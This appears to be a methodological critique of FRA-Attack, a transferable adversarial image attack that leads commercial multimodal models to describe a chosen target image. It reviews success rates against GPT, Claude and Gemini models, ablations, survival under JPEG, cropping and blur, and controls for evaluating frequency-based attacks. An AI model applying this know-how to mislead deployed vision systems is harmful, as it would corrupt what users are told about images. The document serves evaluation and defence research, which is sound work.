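With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a rate near 50% and about 2.2 points for the difference between two such rates. Using the same pairs for both attacks probably reduces the second figure a little. The lead on Claude Opus 4.6 is therefore well beyond chance, but the leads on the two Gemini models are not clearly beyond it.

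Yuan and colleagues say that the gain was largest on the Anthropic models, but it was slightly larger on Kimi K2.5. They suggest that frequency-based alignment captures visual cues that are stable across models, though they acknowledge that the commercial models' architectures aren't public.

The other three commercial victims were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with extended reasoning turned on, which changed FRA-Attack's ASR by less than three points for each model. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the attack corrupts the model's perception of the image before reasoning starts. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar with OpenAI's o3, which sometimes identified a suspicious area and zoomed in on it but still gave an answer close to the target.

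Gemma 3 is the exception, but its scores are hard to interpret. Four older attacks that succeeded on 0–2% of images on the other models reached 9–16% on Gemma. With a lower threshold for success, they reached 54–68%. The judge seems to rate Gemma's captions as fairly similar to each other even when an attack has little effect. Scoring the captions of unaltered source images would measure this baseline, but the tables don't include those scores.

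One of these older attacks, SSA-CWA, randomly rescales the image's spectrum as the Spectrum Simulation Attack does. Its success rate never exceeded 1% outside Gemma, but this may understate its effectiveness. Zhao and colleagues point out that the SSA-CWA code reads image files in its own order, so they made sure to score each output against its intended target. At the lower threshold, they obtained 10–26% on six newer models, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found 0–7% outside Gemma. If Yuan and colleagues scored some outputs against the wrong targets, that could explain part of the gap, though the two tests also used different victim models and judges.

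### The judge and the keyword check

The ASR depends on GPT-4o's scores for the similarity between each victim model's descriptions of the perturbed and target images. Yuan and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to give 0.5–0.7 to descriptions of the same subject with different perspectives or missing details, and 0.3–0.5 to descriptions that are related but not highly similar. A score above 0.5 therefore roughly means that the victim model's description of the perturbed image identified the target's main subject.

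The threshold affects FRA-Attack's lead as well as its success rate. Each cell gives the ASR of M-Attack-V2 and then of FRA-Attack:

| Threshold | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 71.6 → 75.4 | 92.2 → 94.2 | 84.1 → 84.4 |
| 0.5 | 37.9 → 44.5 | 64.5 → 76.8 | 47.5 → 50.8 |
| 0.7 | 21.8 → 26.8 | 45.4 → 58.5 | 28.1 → 32.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 → 3.8 | 6.5 → 12.1 | 2.3 → 4.0 |

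At a threshold of 0.3, both attacks nearly always succeed on Claude, so their success rates can't differ much. Yuan and colleagues say that the ranking of the methods is consistent across thresholds, but Gemma isn't the only exception. M-Attack-V2 is slightly ahead on Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning at 0.3 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash at 0.7 and 0.9. Average similarity, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is also higher for FRA-Attack on the three models in the table, by 0.042, 0.077 and 0.019.

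To check the judge's results, the researchers also counted keywords. GPT-4o picked up to three nouns from the description of the target, and the researchers looked for these nouns or their synonyms in the description of the perturbed image. The loosest criterion requires one keyword, the next a majority and the strictest all of them. FRA-Attack had the highest match rate in 15 of 18 combinations of victim model and criterion, each tested on about 100 pairs.

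Yuan and colleagues call this check "judgment-free", but GPT-4o chose the keywords. Li and colleagues, who introduced the measure, used keywords written by people. The substitution may not matter much, because Zhao and colleagues found that keywords from GPT-6 Astra led to the same decision as human-written ones in 87–93% of cases.

The paper also claims that FRA-Attack's lead over M-Attack-V2 grows as the criterion gets stricter. This fits the results on GPT-5.4, where the lead is 1, −2 and 9 points from the loosest criterion to the strictest, but not those on Gemini 3 Flash (6, 9 and 1 points) or Claude Opus 4.6 (6, 4 and 6 points).

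### Newer models

All three companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two later sets of tests used newer models, but neither applied FRA-Attack to them.

In a revised version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues tested the three earlier attacks on 1,000 pairs, with a threshold of 0.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge:

| Victim | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
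|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 36% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 26% | 33% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32% | 24% | 61% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 91% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72% | 78% | 88% |

M-Attack-V2 also reached 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on 100 pairs. Newer models are therefore still vulnerable to perturbations computed on CLIP, though OpenAI's models seem harder to attack than the others.

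*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports the other test. Its attack averaged 66.7% on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, compared with 45.2% for MPCAttack, the best earlier attack in the comparison.

The retests also show how much results on 100 pairs can vary. Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 76%, 72% and 58% for M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna in three different tables, apparently with the same settings. Yuan and colleagues averaged several runs and say their own results varied by at most two or three points between runs.

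### How much does the gradient filter add?

FRA-Attack's lead over other attacks doesn't show that filtering the gradient helps, since the attacks differ in several ways. Yuan and colleagues therefore removed each of its two frequency-based parts in turn:

| Version | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 37.9% | 64.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| FRA-Attack without FGR | 39.0% | 72.7% | 53.1% | 54.9% |
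| FRA-Attack without patch alignment | 38.7% | 74.0% | 48.1% | 53.6% |
| Full FRA-Attack | 44.5% | 76.8% | 50.8% | 57.4% |

Adding FGR raised the ASR by 5.5 points on GPT-5.4 and 4.1 points on Claude, but lowered it by 2.3 points on Gemini. The average gain was 2.4 points, with a standard error between about 1.2 and 2.1 points, depending on how often the three victim models fail on the same pairs. The improvement on GPT-5.4 is probably real, but the evidence for an average benefit is weak.

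Yuan and colleagues describe the Gemini result as a "marginal additional gain", although their table shows a loss. They suggest that the surrogates' gradients match Gemini's visual system better than those of the other models. If so, some of the high frequencies that FGR weakens may be useful against Gemini, which would explain the loss. The loss is also small enough to be due to chance.

A version of FRA-Attack with neither FGR nor patch alignment would show how much the rest of the attack contributes. On Claude, FRA-Attack loses 4.1 points without FGR and 2.8 without patch alignment. These losses add up to 6.9 points, but FRA-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 by 12.3. The remaining 5.4 points could come from other differences between the two attacks, such as how they weight the surrogates and update the image. The two parts could also overlap, so that each makes up for some of the loss when the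 other is missing.

Other choices had much larger effects than FGR. On 100 pairs, removing momentum from FRA-Attack lowered its average ASR on the same three models from 60.0% to 38.0%.

### The choice of exponent

Yuan and colleagues compared six values of the exponent p, where a higher value means a stronger filter. They used 100 pairs and averaged the ASR over six victims:

| Exponent p | No filter | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
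|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ASR | 62.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% | 69.0% | 63.0% | 57.0% | 53.5% |

They call p = 1.5 a sharp optimum and explain it as the best balance between removing surrogate-specific noise and keeping transferable signals. But the sampling error is large compared with most of these differences. With 100 pairs, the standard error for a single victim is about 5 points. Averaging six victims would reduce it to 2 points if their errors were independent, but all six received the same images, so the standard error of the average is between 2 and 5 points.

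The dip at p = 0.5 doesn't fit well with the explanation that high frequencies are mainly noise. If they were, weakening them slightly should help slightly, but the result was 2.3 points worse than with no filter. The dip may be due to chance, but then the 6.2-point gain at p = 1.5 may be partly due to chance too. Choosing the best of several noisy results also tends to exaggerate its benefit. On the 1,000 pairs, the gain averaged 4.8 points for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two victim models that were also in the sweep.

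There is better evidence that moderate filtering helps a little. Two filters with different formulas but similar strength had average ASRs of 66.8% and 65.7%, so four moderate filters (including p = 1.0 and p = 1.5) all did better than no filter. Strong filtering was clearly harmful. With p = 3.0, which leaves a wave that repeats every four pixels with 27% of its amplitude, the ASR was 9.3 points lower than without a filter. The high frequencies of the surrogates' gradients must therefore contain something useful against these victims.

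### Where the claim about noise comes from

FGR depends on the premise that surrogate-specific components are mainly high-frequency. For this premise, Yuan and colleagues cite a study of prompt learning, *Frequency-Based Comprehensive Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models* (Liu et al., 2025). Liu et al. train one set of text prompts to match the whole image and another to match "frequency-based local visual information". According to the abstract, the experiments measure how well the adapted models do on benchmarks. The abstract doesn't mention input gradients or adversarial attacks.

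If anything, the good benchmark results suggest that local detail is informative. The premise that it is specific to one model could still be right, but the support for it has to come from FRA-Attack's own experiments, which measure success rates rather than the frequencies at which two models disagree.

### Do the patch frequencies matter?

The evidence for the other frequency-based part is similarly incomplete. FRA-Attack aligns the strongest patch-feature components above a frequency cut-off, and moving this cut-off had almost no effect on the attack success rate. Yuan and colleagues take this to mean that the low and high bands are well separated.

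The result can be read in two other ways. If the strongest components all lie above the highest cut-off tested, moving the cut-off doesn't change which components the attack uses, so the experiment doesn't test whether that choice matters. If moving the cut-off does change the selection, components from different parts of the list work about equally well, which counts against the idea that one band contains the features that models share.

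No run aligned the slow components or a random selection instead. The ablation shows only that removing the patch alignment lowers the average by 3.8 points, and any additional comparison of patch features might recover some of that loss. Using 15 components instead of the default 10 raised the average from 60.0% to 65.0%, and using 20 returned it to 60.0%. With 100 pairs and three victim models, differences of this size could be due to chance.

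### One surrogate or three?

Yuan and colleagues contradict themselves on whether FGR needs several surrogates. They say in the main text that it "remains effective even without surrogate ensembling", but in their list of limitations they say that FGR alone on a single CLIP surrogate doesn't give the same improvement, and that FGR is best understood as a regulariser for an ensemble.

The experiment behind the first claim replaced the three surrogates with one:

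| Attack, with a single CLIP surrogate | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| FOA-Attack | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 7% | 13% | 7% |
| FRA-Attack | 6% | 23% | 14% |

FRA-Attack did best on two of the three victim models, but the test used the full method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of FGR. The advantage may come from patch alignment.

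If FGR removes surrogate-specific noise, as the frequency explanation holds, it should help at least as much with one surrogate as with three, because averaging three surrogates' gradients already cancels some of that noise. The limitation they describe suggests the opposite. They attribute FGR's benefit to "cross-model phase diversity" in the ensemble, but FGR applies the same factors whatever the phases are. Testing a single surrogate with and without FGR would be more informative than either statement.

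The paper lists two other limitations. The method assumes smooth spectra like those of natural photographs, so it may not suit line drawings or screenshots full of text. The tests also covered only image descriptions, so they don't show whether the gains would carry over to specific questions about an image or to longer conversations.

### Compression, cropping and blur

If FGR shifts the perturbation towards low frequencies, the attack should survive defences that remove fine detail. Yuan and colleagues tested this by processing 100 perturbed images before showing them to the victims. The first row below comes from another 100-pair experiment with the same attack, and the M-Attack-V2 figures are in brackets:

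| Processing | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 82% | 55% |
| JPEG compression | 48% (35%) | 80% (71%) | 55% (45%) |
| Central crop, enlarged again | 59% (47%) | 83% (67%) | 63% (51%) |
| Gaussian blur | 3% (5%) | 29% (21%) | 22% (13%) |

Cropping gave no protection, and on GPT-5.4 it seems to have helped the attack. One possible reason is that attacks of this family train on random crops, which cover the centre of the photograph more often than the borders. Cropping would then remove parts that still show the original content.

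JPEG compression made no clear difference either. Yuan and colleagues see this as support for FGR, which they say steers the perturbation towards "lower-frequency, defense-resistant directions". But M-Attack-V2, which has no such filter, also withstood JPEG compression well in Zhao and colleagues' tests on older models. Its ASR went from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7, though it fell from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5.

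The blur is much harder to reconcile with a low-frequency perturbation. It had a standard deviation of only half a pixel, which makes it weaker than FGR itself:

| Wave repeats every | 8 pixels | 4 pixels | 2 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the blur | 94% | 79% | 57% |
| Kept by FGR, p = 1.5 | 75% | 52% | 16% |

This mild blur lowered the average ASR from 60% to 18%. Halving the pixel budget, which limits every frequency, still left an average of 28.3%, although the attack had the advantage of computing a new perturbation for the smaller budget. The blur barely affects slow variation but lowered the ASR more, which suggests that FRA-Attack still depends heavily on fine detail. The sign step may be part of the reason, since it restores some of the high frequencies that FGR removes.

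The blur also removed about the same share of FRA-Attack's success as it did of M-Attack-V2's, the unfiltered attack. FRA-Attack kept 30% of its original average ASR, and M-Attack-V2 kept about 26% of its average on the 1,000 pairs. No defence test compares FRA-Attack with and without FGR.

Blur weakens the attack substantially while JPEG does not weaken it at all, which is puzzling. At the quality used, JPEG typically rounds the finest brightness components of each block to multiples of about 50. A perturbation of ±16 levels with a flat spectrum has components of about 16, so JPEG would remove most of the finest ones in smooth areas. The attack may depend on frequencies that JPEG preserves, or the blur may have been stronger than the paper states. Measuring the ASR at several blur strengths would help distinguish these explanations.

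## How can one tell whether a method removed surrogate-specific noise?

A filter can raise the ASR without removing anything specific to the surrogate. Sharma and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network, then tested the perturbations on the same network with a preprocessor in front. The surrogate and the victim had identical weights, so the gradient contained no surrogate-specific noise to remove. A low-frequency mask still raised the untargeted ASR by a large margin.

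At least four other explanations could account for such a gain, and each needs its own control:

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The filter leaves fewer directions to search | Keep equally many components elsewhere in the spectrum |
| The filter steadies the steps, as averaging does | Give every method the same number of gradients and the same momentum |
| Slow variation survives the victim's resizing or compression | Apply the same preprocessing to all methods, then repeat without any |
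| The perturbation changes the picture more | Compare methods at equal perceptual distance, not only at an equal pixel budget |

The equal-size masks used by Sharma and colleagues control for the first explanation. A gradual filter such as FGR scales frequencies without deleting any, so the equivalent control is to assign the same scaling factors to frequencies at random.

### Equal computation

The surrogate's gradient changes from one step to the next, and where it is close to zero, a tiny change can reverse the sign step. A low-pass filter may steady the steps by averaging neighbouring pixels, as can momentum or averaging gradients over altered copies of the image. If a filter's advantage disappears once the unfiltered attack averages enough gradients, the filter helped by smoothing the optimisation with less computation.

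Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, applied this control to three attacks that average many gradients per step, including variance tuning. Each attack came with its own theory of why it transferred. For each one, they built a simple baseline that used the same kind of random changes to the image and the same number of gradients. All three baselines did better than the corresponding attacks, so averaging may explain the gains.

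They also report that the translation-invariant attack works better when it actually shifts the image than when it blurs the gradient. The low-pass filter was therefore a poor substitute for averaging over real shifts on their undefended victim models.

*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives another example. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and a ResNet-50 as the victim, variance tuning with 20 copies per step reached 68.6%. An older attack that randomly resizes and pads the image reached 65.4% with one copy per step and 76.5% with 20.

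Methods given equal computation need not run for the same number of steps. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks peak within about ten steps and may then get worse, while most other iterative attacks need more. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) also reports that the momentum attack transfers best at an intermediate step. Comparing methods at one fixed number of steps can therefore favour either method. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success against the number of steps.

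### The victim's preprocessing

Many classifiers resize and crop an image before they process it, which weakens high-frequency variation. For example, if a victim enlarges a 224-pixel image to 256 pixels by linear interpolation, stripes that repeat every two pixels keep only about a third of their energy, while those that repeat every four pixels keep two-thirds and those that repeat every 32 pixels keep 99%. A low-frequency perturbation would therefore have an advantage even if the surrogate and the victim agreed equally well at all frequencies.

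Li and colleagues found that researchers often leave out the victims' usual preprocessing. With perturbations from a ResNet-50, the victims' average accuracy was 86.2% without preprocessing and 87.8% with it. Testing the filtered and unfiltered attacks with and without preprocessing would show how much this matters for a filter. If the filter helps because its perturbations survive preprocessing better, its advantage should shrink when the victim receives the pixels directly.

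Defences that try to clean the image also differ in what they remove. Zhao and colleagues tested NRP, a network trained to remove perturbations, and DiffPure, which adds Gaussian noise and then removes it with an image generator. An ordinary PGD attack succeeded on 78.9% of images against NRP and 13.1% against DiffPure. But CDA, which trains a network to generate perturbations, succeeded on 3.9% against NRP and 62.0% against DiffPure.

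Zhao and colleagues attribute this to frequency. They say that NRP learned to remove smooth perturbations like those of CDA, whereas DiffPure's noise mainly helps against fine-grained perturbations. They judged the perturbations by their appearance and didn't measure the spectra. If they are right, low frequencies help an attack against DiffPure and hurt it against NRP, even with the same surrogate.

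### Equal visibility

Perturbations with the same pixel budget can differ greatly in visibility. In example images at 16/255, Sharma and colleagues could see their low-frequency perturbations but not the unrestricted ones. RBC Borealis adds in its summary of the work that the visible changes don't alter what people recognise, so a picture of a standing woman still looks like one.

Attacks also use different amounts of the budget. Zhao and colleagues compared 23 transfer attacks with PGD on five measures of visible change, and nearly all were more visible than PGD at the same limit. One of the measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, depends on the average squared change per pixel. Its values imply that PGD used about 39% of the energy the limit allows and the momentum attack about 83%. Momentum makes successive steps more alike, so they add up instead of cancelling. A filter could have the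 same effect, and the attack might then transfer better simply because it changes the image more.

One can control for perceptual distance by lowering each method's budget until the average distance is the same, and then comparing success rates. But the result may depend on how distance is measured. A common measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure. Petrov and Hospedales (2019) used it alongside a pixel limit in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*.

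SSIM can favour smooth perturbations. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the RFA attack, which uses an adversarially trained surrogate and produces mainly smooth changes, scored better than PGD on SSIM (0.75 against 0.71, where higher is better) but worse on the other four measures, including colour difference. Researchers comparing frequency bands should therefore match perturbations on several measures or ask people to judge the images. In the same study, ten graduate students compared 3,000 pairs of perturbed images and rated the attacks that use trained generators as the most visible.

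### Comparing gradients band by band

Even if a method passes all four controls, this doesn't show that it removed surrogate-specific components. To test that directly, one can compute the input gradients of several models on the same images and check whether they agree in each frequency band. Let ŝ[k] and ĝ[k] be the DCT coefficients of the surrogate's and the victim's gradients. Their cosine similarity in band b is

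$$c_b = \frac{\sum_{k \in b} \hat{s}[k]\,\hat{g}[k]}{\sqrt{\sum_{k \in b} \hat{s}[k]^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{k \in b} \hat{g}[k]^2}}$$

This is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction within the band, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The frequency hypothesis predicts values clearly above zero at low frequencies and close to zero at high ones.

Each band needs its own baseline. Two random directions in a band of m coefficients typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√m. In a 224-pixel colour image, the lowest 16×16 coefficients of each channel make up a band with m = 768, so the chance level is about 0.036. For the remaining coefficients, it is about 0.003. A similarity of 0.02 on one image would therefore be consistent with chance in the low band but strong evidence of agreement in the high one. Real gradients concentrate their energy in fewer coefficients, which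 raises the chance level, so a better baseline keeps the sizes of the victim's coefficients and randomizes their signs.

Three more comparisons would help to explain any agreement:

- **An untrained network with the victim's architecture.** If its gradient agrees with the surrogate's, the cause is the layers and not what the victim learned. Muzellec and colleagues used an untrained ResNet50 in a similar way, but to compare the amount of high-frequency power and not the direction of the gradients.
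- **The victim's gradient for a different image.** Agreement here points to a pattern that doesn't depend on the picture, such as a fixed grid.
- **A second copy of the surrogate, trained from a different random start.** The architecture and the training images are the same, so low agreement in some band would show that its directions are largely an accident of training.

The gradients must all be taken with respect to the same pixels, through each model's own resizing, because otherwise matching patterns may be misaligned. Repeating the measurement at several steps of the attack would also make sense, since two models' gradients may be similar at the original image and diverge later.

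A band's contribution to the victim's loss is proportional to the similarity times the lengths of both gradients in that band. High similarity therefore doesn't by itself make a band important, and a band with low similarity can still contribute a lot if both gradients are large there.

### Removing one band at a time

The second half of the direct test is to remove one band from the perturbation and measure how much the attack's success falls on the surrogate and on the victims separately. Success should fall only on the surrogate if the band is surrogate-specific, and on both if the band is shared. If success changes on neither, the band was noise for all the models rather than surrogate-specific noise.

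The following example is invented. Each model's gradient has six coefficients, two per band:

| Band | Surrogate | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Middle | (2, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| High | (3, −3) | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |

The surrogate's similarity to each victim is 0.95 in the low band and 0.32 in the middle band. In the high band, it is 0 for victim A and 1 for victim B. The victims have the same energy in every band, so one couldn't detect this difference from their spectra.

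Suppose that the attacker takes a small step along the surrogate's gradient. If the losses are linear, they rise in proportion to these numbers:

| Band removed | Surrogate | Victim A | Victim B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 20 | 32 |
| Low | 26 | 2 | 14 |
| Middle | 38 | 18 | 30 |
| High | 28 | 20 | 20 |
| High, with the rest enlarged to the original length | 35.9 | 25.6 | 25.6 |

For victim A, the high band is surrogate-specific. Removing it reduces the attack's effect on the surrogate by 39% but does not reduce the effect on A. The attacker can then use the freed budget to enlarge the other bands, which raises the effect on A by 28%. The same filter reduces the effect on victim B, even after the other bands are enlarged. Anyone who calls a band surrogate-specific therefore has to say for which victims.

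Researchers should report the results in both of the last two rows. Removing a band without enlarging the rest shows how much the band contributed. To find out whether an attacker should remove the band, they also need the result of enlarging the rest after removing it.

In a real test, the success rate on the surrogate may be too close to 100% to show any drop. One can then use a smaller pixel budget or record the value of the loss function.

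Sharma and colleagues come close to this test, because they measured success on the attacked network itself. On the undefended NASNet, the low mask reduced success, just as it slightly reduced transfer from other ordinary networks, so the frequencies it removed were useful in both cases. On an adversarially trained network, the mask raised the success of single-step untargeted attacks. Removing a surrogate-specific component can't explain this gain, because it occurred on the surrogate itself, as did the single-step gains of SGM and LinBP. Sharma and colleagues suggest that low-frequency perturbations take fewer steps to find. With ten steps, the mask no longer helped the untargeted attack on this network.

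### Baselines, tuning and the choice of victims

Large benchmarks have found that many published gains depend on a weak baseline. Li and colleagues implemented more than 30 methods in TA-Bench. They tested 16 that modify the surrogate, its loss or its gradient, adding each first to a plain iterated attack and then to a stronger one. The stronger attack adds momentum and random noise, shifts and resizes the image, and randomly drops patches of the perturbation. The table shows the victims' average accuracy without any of these methods and with each of three methods (lower means a stronger attack). NAA, the third method, attacks the features in a middle layer that matter most to the surrogate's output.

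| Method and surrogate | Added to the plain attack | Added to the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| SGM, ResNet-50 | 87.8% → 72.6% | 35.7% → 32.0% |
| LinBP, VGG-19 | 91.2% → 86.7% | 48.3% → 48.2% |
| NAA, average of ten surrogates | 91.6% → 72.7% | 42.4% → 42.6% |

NAA's advantage disappears. SGM still helps, but with this surrogate its gain falls from 15 points to less than 4. A new gradient filter should therefore show a gain when added to the strongest available attack.

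Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, using TransferAttack, a benchmark of more than a hundred attacks. Variance tuning, from 2021, averaged 52.7%, while some later gradient methods averaged 36–40%. Wang and colleagues infer that the later papers left out relevant baselines.

Tuning a filter on the victims can also exaggerate its gain. Every filter has at least one setting, such as a cut-off or FGR's exponent, and a transfer attacker can't see which value works best on an unknown model. Li and colleagues chose each method's settings on 500 separate images. They then tested the methods on the main images, and also on 15 further victims that they hadn't used to choose the settings. Their main conclusions held, although the best combination of method and surrogate changed.

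The result can depend on which victim models are tested. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) provides ten models, all Inception networks, ResNets or combinations of the two. Li and colleagues say they would have drawn different conclusions from such a set. For example, one attack that trains a generator against a ResNet-152 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to 7.2% but left a vision transformer's at 85.8%.

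For frequency methods, the mix of defended and undefended victims matters most. These averages come from the TransferAttack results with a ResNet-50 surrogate, leaving out the surrogate itself:

| Attack | Seven undefended victims | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Momentum with a blurred gradient | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| Spectrum Simulation Attack | 75.6% | 53.1% |
| Mixed-frequency inputs | 71.3% | 57.5% |
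| Block shuffle and rotation | 84.5% | 54.3% |

Over all 13 models, the momentum attack averages 38.3% without the blur and 38.8% with it, which suggests that the blur has no effect. In fact it helps against defences and hurts elsewhere. The mixed-frequency attack by Qian and colleagues, which contains a hidden low-pass filter, differs from the Spectrum Simulation Attack in the same way. (The attacks use different numbers of gradients per step, so the table doesn't rank them fairly.)

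An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with the victim's error rate on clean images. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, one adversarially trained victim misclassified 22.2% of clean images. PGD's "success rate" against it was 22.1%, so the attack did not raise the error rate.

### How many images are enough?

Small gains need large tests. Suppose that two methods attack the same pairs of source and target photographs. Pairs on which both succeed or both fail don't show which method is better, so only the disagreements count. If the methods disagree on a share p of the pairs and the true gain is d, the number of pairs needed is about

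$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p} + 0.84\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (the test's power). If the new method alone succeeds on 13% of pairs and the old one alone on 7%, the methods disagree on 20% of pairs and the gain is 6 points. The formula then gives about 430 pairs.

With 100 pairs, the expected split is 13 to 7. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least that uneven about 26% of the time, so this result would be weak evidence. A test of this size would detect the 6-point gain only about a quarter of the time. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same amount of disagreement would take about 3,900 pairs. Using different images for each method is less efficient, and detecting a 6-point gain would then take nearly 1,100 images per method if success rates were near 50%.

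Zhao and colleagues found no statistical analysis in any of the original papers on the 23 attacks they tested. They repeated their own tests five times on 1,000 images, and the standard deviation was at most 1.3 points. But 16 attacks gave identical results every time because they involve no random choices. The repeats measured the randomness of the attacks, not how much the results would change with other images. On Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, they tested each attack on only 100 images, too few to detect small differences. Authors could make comparisons between two methods easier to judge by publishing the number of images on which only one method succeeded, which readers can't work out from the success rates.
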